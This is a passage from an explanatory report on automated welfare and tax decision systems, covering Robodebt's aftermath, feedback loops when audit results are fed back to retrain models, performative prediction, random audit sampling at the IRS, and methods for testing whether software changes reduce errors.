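Sometimes the officials who find a problem have no power to change the rule. The 2014 advice implied that averaging would need new legislation. Passing it would have taken time and exposed the idea to public debate, and the officials developing the scheme had a rushed timetable. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks it very likely that competent independent legal advice would have stopped the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law.

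Australian budget proposals must now state whether they need legislation and include any legal advice on the question. Under this rule, ministers would have received the 2014 advice. They might not have read it, since they paid little attention to attachments, so the statement in the proposal itself may be more valuable than the attached advice.

Changing the law does not automatically change the software that applies it. An amendment in April 2022 let officials decide whether to cancel unemployment payments when people had not met certain requirements. Cancellation had previously been compulsory, and the software kept cancelling payments automatically. After the employment department recognised the problem, it took ten months to pause the penalties. In December 2025 it promised that a public servant would always be involved in these sanctions. This restores the discretion the law requires,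 provided the official exercises it.

### The cost of reopening old cases

If an agency admits that a rule was wrong, it may have to find and correct years of earlier decisions. The Department of Human Services had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously identical earnings in successive fortnights even to count the cases that reached the tribunal. The more decisions the software makes, the more the agency may have to correct, so it has the strongest reason to resist admitting an error when the error is widespread.

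The government eventually cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, without first recalculating what each person owed. This was much quicker than making 794,000 new decisions, and claimants did not have to search for old payslips again. It probably also cancelled some debts for real overpayments. The refunds did not compensate people for their distress, and the class action continued. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million for those affected.

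Parliament passed a retrospective law in 2025 to deal with earnings that overlapped two benefit fortnights, along with a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary. Such a law can spare an agency from reopening old decisions, but it also changes people's rights after the event. The old decisions were hard to correct because judges disagreed about the right method. The tribunal gave one answer in 2024, a majority of the Federal Court gave another in 2025, and the High Court dismissed an appeal from that ruling in 2026. If the agency had recalculated 100,000 cases after the tribunal's decision, it might have had to recalculate them again.

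British officials faced a similar problem with Universal Credit, where a claimant's benefit can swing widely depending on when their wages arrive. According to Carney, the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. Claimants with irregular pay dates therefore bore some of the cost of the inflexible design.

### Privacy and data protection

Privacy rules can make errors harder to trace. The old Australian tribunal held its hearings in private, which protected claimants but prevented their advisers from learning that others had already won on the same point. Each new claimant had to argue the point from scratch, even though the department knew about every ruling.

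The new tribunal can publish its reasons with the names removed. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, roughly 2% of the 4,358 such cases it had finished by the end of June. This may be enough if staff choose well, because one clear ruling on a rule can help everyone affected by it. But second-tier welfare hearings, which were public under the old tribunal, are now closed, so outsiders depend more on the tribunal's choices about what to publish.

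Data protection rules do not always explain why known errors persist. DWP already holds the records it would need to prevent much of the £62 million in errors involving other benefits. Limits on using ethnicity data did obstruct checks for bias, but the EU relaxed them so recently that it is not yet clear whether agencies will take advantage of the change.

### Savings that depend on the error

Correcting Robodebt would have removed the savings that justified it, which the government eventually expected to reach $4 billion or more. According to Priergaard, the Department of Human Services was so reluctant to give them up because the cabinet's expenditure committee regularly required departments to find savings. This department could not change welfare policy, which belonged to another department, so it could save money only by running services more cheaply or enforcing the rules more strictly.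 Automated debt collection did both. Reports to the minister in 2016 described record numbers of reviews and large savings but omitted the problems staff had raised.

The royal commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind savings from compliance measures. The government has done this, which should make implausible forecasts easier to challenge. There is no evidence yet that it has stopped any, and Priergaard argues that the reforms do not change the pressure to find savings.

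Britain has a milder version of the same incentive. DWP aims to reduce overpayments across the welfare system to 2.8% of spending by 2028-29, but the target does not include the £1.2 billion that officials underpay. If DWP corrected £100 million of those underpayments, it would spend £100 million more and be almost no closer to its target.

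## What goes wrong when results are fed back into a model?

An agency that decides to act on a finding can correct a coded rule, change the threshold above which a model refers cases, or retrain the model on newer outcomes. Each change fixes a different kind of fault, and retraining can make some faults worse.

### What each change can repair

When a coded rule misstates the statute, correcting it fixes the error for every later claimant. The correction does not help claimants whose records are incomplete, and it does not reopen refusals already issued.

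Moving a threshold changes how many cases officials see but not how the model ranks them, so a model that overrates the risk of older claimants will do so at any threshold. Suppose a model refers 2,000 claims and officials find 600 of them wrong. With a lower threshold, it refers 4,000 and they find 900 wrong. The agency catches 300 more wrong claims but also investigates 1,700 more people whose claims were in order.

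Retraining lets a model pick up a new type of fraud or drop a pattern that has faded. But the new model still predicts the outcome the agency chose for the old one, and sometimes that choice is the problem. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods.

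Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers. The main IRS programme for auditing them looks for overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate audits with other targets. A model that selected people by their total unpaid tax of any kind would have chosen Black claimants of the credit less often than other claimants. People who had hidden business income owed the largest sums, and they were disproportionately not Black.

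Retraining on more data about overclaimed credits would have kept the old target, so much of the gap would probably have remained. Changing the target costs money because audits of business income are more expensive. The IRS keeps its actual selection method confidential, so the simulation is better evidence of what causes the gap than of how much a new target would narrow it in practice.

### How checks come to follow earlier checks

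Retraining can also go wrong because the agency chose which cases to check. Suppose two groups of claimants, A and B, each make 10,000 claims, 5% of which contain errors. The agency checks 1,000 claims a year, 800 of them from A for historical reasons. Officials find 40 errors in A and 10 in B.

The counts of 40 and 10 are accurate, but they mostly reflect how many checks each group received. If the agency allocates next year's checks in proportion to the errors found, the 80/20 split between A and B continues indefinitely, apart from chance variation. If it sends every check to the group where officials found most errors, nobody checks B again, and B's error rate could rise from 5% to 20% without appearing in any figure.

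Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how such a loop behaves. They modelled it as an urn containing a red ball for each recorded crime in one area and a black ball for each recorded crime in another. Each day someone draws a ball, returns it, and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

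When the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends on the starting counts and on luck. An urn that starts with 40 red and 10 black balls will on average end up 80% red, and usually between about 70% and 90%. When the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the area with 11%, though this can take a long time. If each year's visits were divided in proportion to the previous year's finds, an even split would become 72% to 28% after ten years and 92% to 8% after 25.

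Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there, but Ensign and colleagues showed that they do not remove it. Ensign's team also simulated policing in two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, using earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac on the policing software PredPol. Based on estimated crime rates, the neighbourhood with more crime should have received 56.7% of the police. When the urn model used only crimes that officers found, it eventually assigned all the police to that neighbourhood.

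Their correction discards some of the finds from the area that officers visit most. In the benefits example, the agency would drop 80% of the errors found in A and 20% of those found in B, leaving eight in each. To avoid wasting data, it can weight the errors instead, as in a stratified sample. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson estimation:

- a claim in A had an 8% chance of a check, so each error found there counts as 12.5, and 40 × 12.5 = 500
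- a claim in B had a 2% chance, so each error counts as 50, and 10 × 50 = 500

The estimate is now correct, at 500 wrong claims in each group. In the Oakland simulations, the correction brought the split close to the true crime rates, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

Ensign and colleagues assumed in their simulations that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate everywhere. They acknowledge that the correction might fail otherwise. Weighting also cannot supply outcomes for kinds of claims that officials never check.

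### When the prediction changes the outcome

So far the true error rates have stayed the same whatever the agency did, but they often change because people respond to being checked, warned or refused. Researchers call it performative prediction when a prediction leads to an action that changes the thing predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the theory, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced to machine learning in 2020.

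Suppose a benefits agency predicts what share of claimants will misreport their earnings, and sets the number of checks to match. Without checks, 10% would misreport, but the prospect of a check deters some of them:

actual rate = 10% − 0.5 × predicted rate

The agency first predicts that 10% will misreport, so it carries out many checks, and only 5% misreport. It retrains the model on that result, predicts 5% and relaxes its checks, and 7.5% misreport. In the next round it predicts 7.5%, and 6.25% misreport. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the outcome settle at about 6.7%.

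At that point the model is "performatively stable", meaning that retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they generate give no reason to doubt them. A better model may still exist. In the example, the original prediction of 10% was wrong but brought misreporting down to 5%, whereas the accurate prediction leaves it at 6.7%. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) describes accuracy as potentially paradoxical. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction is always possible in such settings but often undesirable.

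Retraining does not always settle down. If claimants reacted more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5, a prediction of 10% would eliminate misreporting, the retrained model would predict zero, checks would stop, and misreporting would return to 10%. The agency would swing between the two each time it retrained. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if

ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes: γ is how sharply the loss rises around its lowest point, and β how much its slope shifts when the data change. With half the squared error as the loss, both are 1 in this example, so a response of 0.5 meets the condition and one of 1.2 does not. An agency can rarely measure ε in advance. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points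 out that an organisation which keeps retraining also has a less than optimal model in use the whole time.

Whether the model overestimates or underestimates depends on what the agency does with the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, gives a medical example of overestimation. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors give the patient lower priority for treatment, and the patient dies. Retraining on that outcome reinforces the same prediction for similar patients, and the model's measured accuracy may even improve.

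Successful action has the opposite effect. If an agency warns the claimants whom its model scores as risky, and they correct their forms before payment, the database will record claims without errors. A model retrained on those records will score such claimants as safe, so the warnings will stop and the errors will return. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls the distortion that an earlier model leaves in the training data "performative bias". It treats such models as predicting the risk that would exist if nobody used the system, rather than the risk in the latest records. An agency can observe that risk directly only by handling some cases without the model.

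### Officials' verdicts as training data

Many models learn from officials' past decisions, including those in which officials missed something. The IRS adjusts its audit results for underpayment that its examiners probably failed to detect. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), this adjustment raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreported from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If that is right, examiners find only about half of the underreported tax, and a model trained on their unadjusted findings would treat many returns with hidden income as accurate.

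Examiners also look for different things. In one IRS pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and ordinary examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and GAO reports that they generally identified different potential problems. A model trained on either group's work would learn to flag what that group tends to flag. The adjustment for undetected tax doesn't show which group was right, because it can also amplify examiners' mistaken findings.

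Verdicts are worse training data if the model influenced them. An official who is unsure about a claim may refuse it because a computer flagged it, and retraining will count that refusal as evidence of fraud. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes earlier research in which heavy reliance on a model's predictions raised its rate of false alarms once it was trained on the results. DWP's promised retraining of its advances model would carry the same risk, although hiding the score from officials should reduce it.

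Gower-Winter and Krempl propose detecting such effects by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. In a benefits office, the agency could take claims that the model has flagged and show the flag to officials in a random half of them. If officials refuse 10% of the claims without a visible flag and 12% of those with one, the number of claims needed in each half is

n = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

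where s is the sum of the two rates and d the difference between them. With s at 0.22 and d at 0.02, n is about 1,880. For rates of 10% and 20% it would be only 98, and for 10% and 11% about 7,200. These are minimum figures, at which the test would detect a real effect only about half the time, so a careful agency would use about twice as many.

Withholding a true flag is much easier to defend than inventing a false one. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that assigning predictions at random may be unethical when the stakes are high, such as when a prediction decides whether a patient receives palliative or curative care. Small effects may remain undetectable in such cases because nobody can justify an experiment large enough to find them.

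### Keeping part of the checking random

The simplest protection against these loops is to always choose a fixed share of checks at random. If the agency in the first example chose 100 of its 1,000 checks this way, about 50 would fall on group B. In those 50, the agency would find two or three errors in a normal year and about ten if B's error rate rose to 20%. It would probably notice that increase, but it could miss a rise from 5% to 8% for years.

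In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues from Stanford and the IRS tested how much money a tax authority loses by keeping some randomness in its choice of audits. They used the IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2014, in which examiners had checked whole returns almost line by line. Each year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. It had to find unpaid tax and estimate the average underpayment among all taxpayers.

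They compared always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, choosing a tenth at random, and a new method called adaptive bin sampling. The new method sorts returns into bins by predicted underpayment and draws more often from the high bins, but gives every return a known chance of selection. It can then use that chance to weight the results, as in the correction for policing data.

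| How the program chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| A tenth at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for more revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0 points | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5 points | 38.3% |
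| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |

The margins of error on the first four revenue figures overlap, so keeping some randomness reduced revenue little or not at all. A random tenth cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. Adaptive bins removed nearly all of the bias but made the estimate vary much more. Taking bias and spread together, a typical estimate was off by roughly 10% with the random tenth and by 25% or more with adaptive bins. Adaptive bins are still attractive for official statistics, because their errors average out over the years and a bias does not.

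The revenue figures are also evidence that not every feedback loop runs away. Always choosing the returns with the highest predictions found as much tax as any other method, and the program did not get stuck on one kind of return. Henderson and colleagues think that errors in its predictions and yearly changes in the returns made it try different kinds of return by accident. They warn that this might not happen in a larger population. The study replayed old audits, so it could not show how taxpayers would have reacted to a different policy. *Beyond Ads* (2021), by four of the same researchers, had already identified possible uses for similar methods in deciding benefit claims and inspecting workplaces, where results also tend to come late and in batches.

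The IRS has long trained its main selection formula only on random audits, which keeps the formula's past selections out of its training data. But it has been cutting those audits, from about 14,200 for tax year 2015 to 4,000 for 2021. A model chose 2,500 of the 4,000 because they were likely to produce a large tax change. GAO describes the other 1,500, about a tenth of the 2015 total, as random selections from across the population. A model now helps select these too, by grouping returns according to how much they might reveal about new kinds of underpayment. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500, which more than doubles the margin of error for that group.

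Ordinary audits cannot easily make up the difference. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, after losing 27% of its examination and collection staff.

Some newer IRS models avoid the loop by learning from current tax returns without using audit results. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) thought this wasted useful evidence. Its report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) explains that one model flags the three items on a return that most deserve examination, but finishes its yearly run before most of the audits are complete. TIGTA wanted the IRS to use the results later, for instance by comparing the items the model flagged with those that examiners added. The IRS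 agreed to do so if staffing allows.

TIGTA suggested that the model stop recommending items that are consistently unproductive, which could create another feedback loop. Examiners would then look at those items less often, so if taxpayers began to abuse one, few audits would reveal the change. The IRS could prevent this by continuing to examine dropped items in a small random sample.

### What random checks cost the people chosen

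People chosen for a random audit have to collect documents, may pay an accountant, and may be frightened. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) describes these people as "guinea pigs" who help the IRS do its job better. American law does not authorise compensation for them.

In 1995, a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for the expenses of people selected for random audits. The proposal failed, and the IRS, under pressure, stopped the audits for about a decade. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS could not update its selection formulas during that time, which probably led to more pointless audits of honest taxpayers. Sparing some people from random audits may therefore have shifted the burden to others wrongly selected by an outdated formula.

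The advocate wants the government to compensate people whose random audits change nothing, and to consider waiving the tax, interest and penalties that the others owe, unless they committed fraud. Compensation looks affordable. If half of 4,000 audits changed nothing and each person received $3,000, it would cost $6 million a year. The waiver is harder to defend, because two people who made the same mistake would owe different amounts if only one was audited at random. The argument for it is that people may be more open with an examiner if being honest doesn't increase what they owe.

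Benefit claimants have less money to fall back on, so a random check that delays a payment could do more harm than a tax audit. An agency can reduce the harm by paying first, checking records it already holds, and asking for documents only when those records leave real doubt. Random selection is fairer in one respect, because it spreads the burden over everybody, whereas a flawed model may check the same kinds of people year after year.

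### Comparing machine and human drafts blind

Software that drafts decisions can create a feedback loop even without a fraud model. If it is trained on past decisions and officials sign most of its drafts unchanged, it will soon be training on its own output. If the agency stops the training to prevent this, the software will keep applying old practice. For example, a parent may claim compensation for earnings lost while caring for a seriously ill child. If doctors recognised the child's condition as serious only after the training stopped, the software would still draft a refusal.

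Some legal scholars have proposed what they call an administrative Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a judge can tell a machine's written answers from a person's. An official and a program each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who does not know which draft is which, chooses the more convincing one, edits it and signs it. The program then learns from the signed decision. A version that takes less work assigns each case at random to a human or machine drafter, and a senior official finalises every decision. In both versions, people still draft some cases from scratch, so new practice can enter the training data.

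The paired version also measures how often the two drafts differ and which one the senior official prefers. Suppose the drafts reach the same outcome in 380 of 400 cases, and in the other 20 the official sides with the human 14 times and with the machine six times. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine, so it would not prove that the human drafts were better. The 20 cases would still be worth reading closely, because they may show that the program lacks a fact or that the rule is unclear.

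The test may favor the better written draft over the more accurate one. A fluent refusal based on the wrong date could beat a clumsy but correct award. To prevent this, the senior official would have to consult the evidence as well as the drafts, which takes time. The agency also has to pay for two drafts of every case, though it could limit the cost by testing only a random 2% of cases. The test also cannot reveal a mistake that both drafters make, such as misreading the statute in the same way.

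### Finding out whether a change worked

Comparing error rates before and after a change is useful only if both figures use the same definition of an error, the same sampling method and the same standard of review. Reviewers should review a mixture of old and new cases without knowing which version of the software handled them. The samples also have to be large. An agency would need to check about 6,700 decisions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, or about 900 from each to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%.

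The agency can test a change to a coded rule more quickly by running both versions on the same stored files and reviewing only the cases where they disagree. Suppose the two versions calculate different benefit amounts in 1,200 of 100,000 files. Reviewers check a random 200 of the 1,200 and find the new version right in 150, the old one right in 30, and neither right in 20. The new version is right in 120 more of the 200 files than the old one, which implies about 720 fewer wrong decisions among the 100,000. A rerun cannot show how claimants or officials will react to the new version, so it is a poor test of a fraud model.

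A staged release can measure those reactions. The agency gives the new version to a random half of its districts and keeps the old one in the rest for several months. Because both halves are in the same season and under the same law, a difference between them is more likely to come from the software. Randomising by district is better than randomising by claim if claimants talk to each other or officials change their habits, but the result is less precise if there are few districts.

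*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) likewise argues that a model should be judged by its effects, compared with an explicit baseline of current practice. It rejects comparison with having no model because nobody can observe this once the model is in use. That is too pessimistic, since an agency can withhold the model from a random share of cases and observe the outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* notes that such hold-out groups raise ethical questions when the model brings people help, because some will go without it. This objection is weaker when the model mainly subjects people to investigation.

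The agency also has to decide what counts as success before it sees the results. TIGTA reported that a new model the IRS piloted for selecting individual returns was expected to bring in more tax per hour of examination, but also to lead to more audits that changed nothing. A treasury and an honest taxpayer might disagree about whether that is an improvement. At the time of the report, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

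Even a well-designed comparison is of limited use if the agency does not wait for the results. For tax year 2019, the IRS selected 4,000 research audits by its traditional method and 4,000 with the help of its new models. It then dropped the traditional method, although GAO found that the full 2019 results would not be ready until late 2024 or soon after. If the new method gets worse in later years, the IRS will have no current sample from the old method for comparison.

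Finally, the agency needs a log that records, for each decision, the version of the rules or model, the threshold, and the period its training data came from. The log should also include whether the agency chose the case at random and the case's chance of selection, which analysts need to weight the results correctly later. In 2024 GAO found that no set of IRS documents contained everything an analyst would need to run or update the models used to select research audits. By August 2025 the IRS had filled most of the gaps, but it had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.
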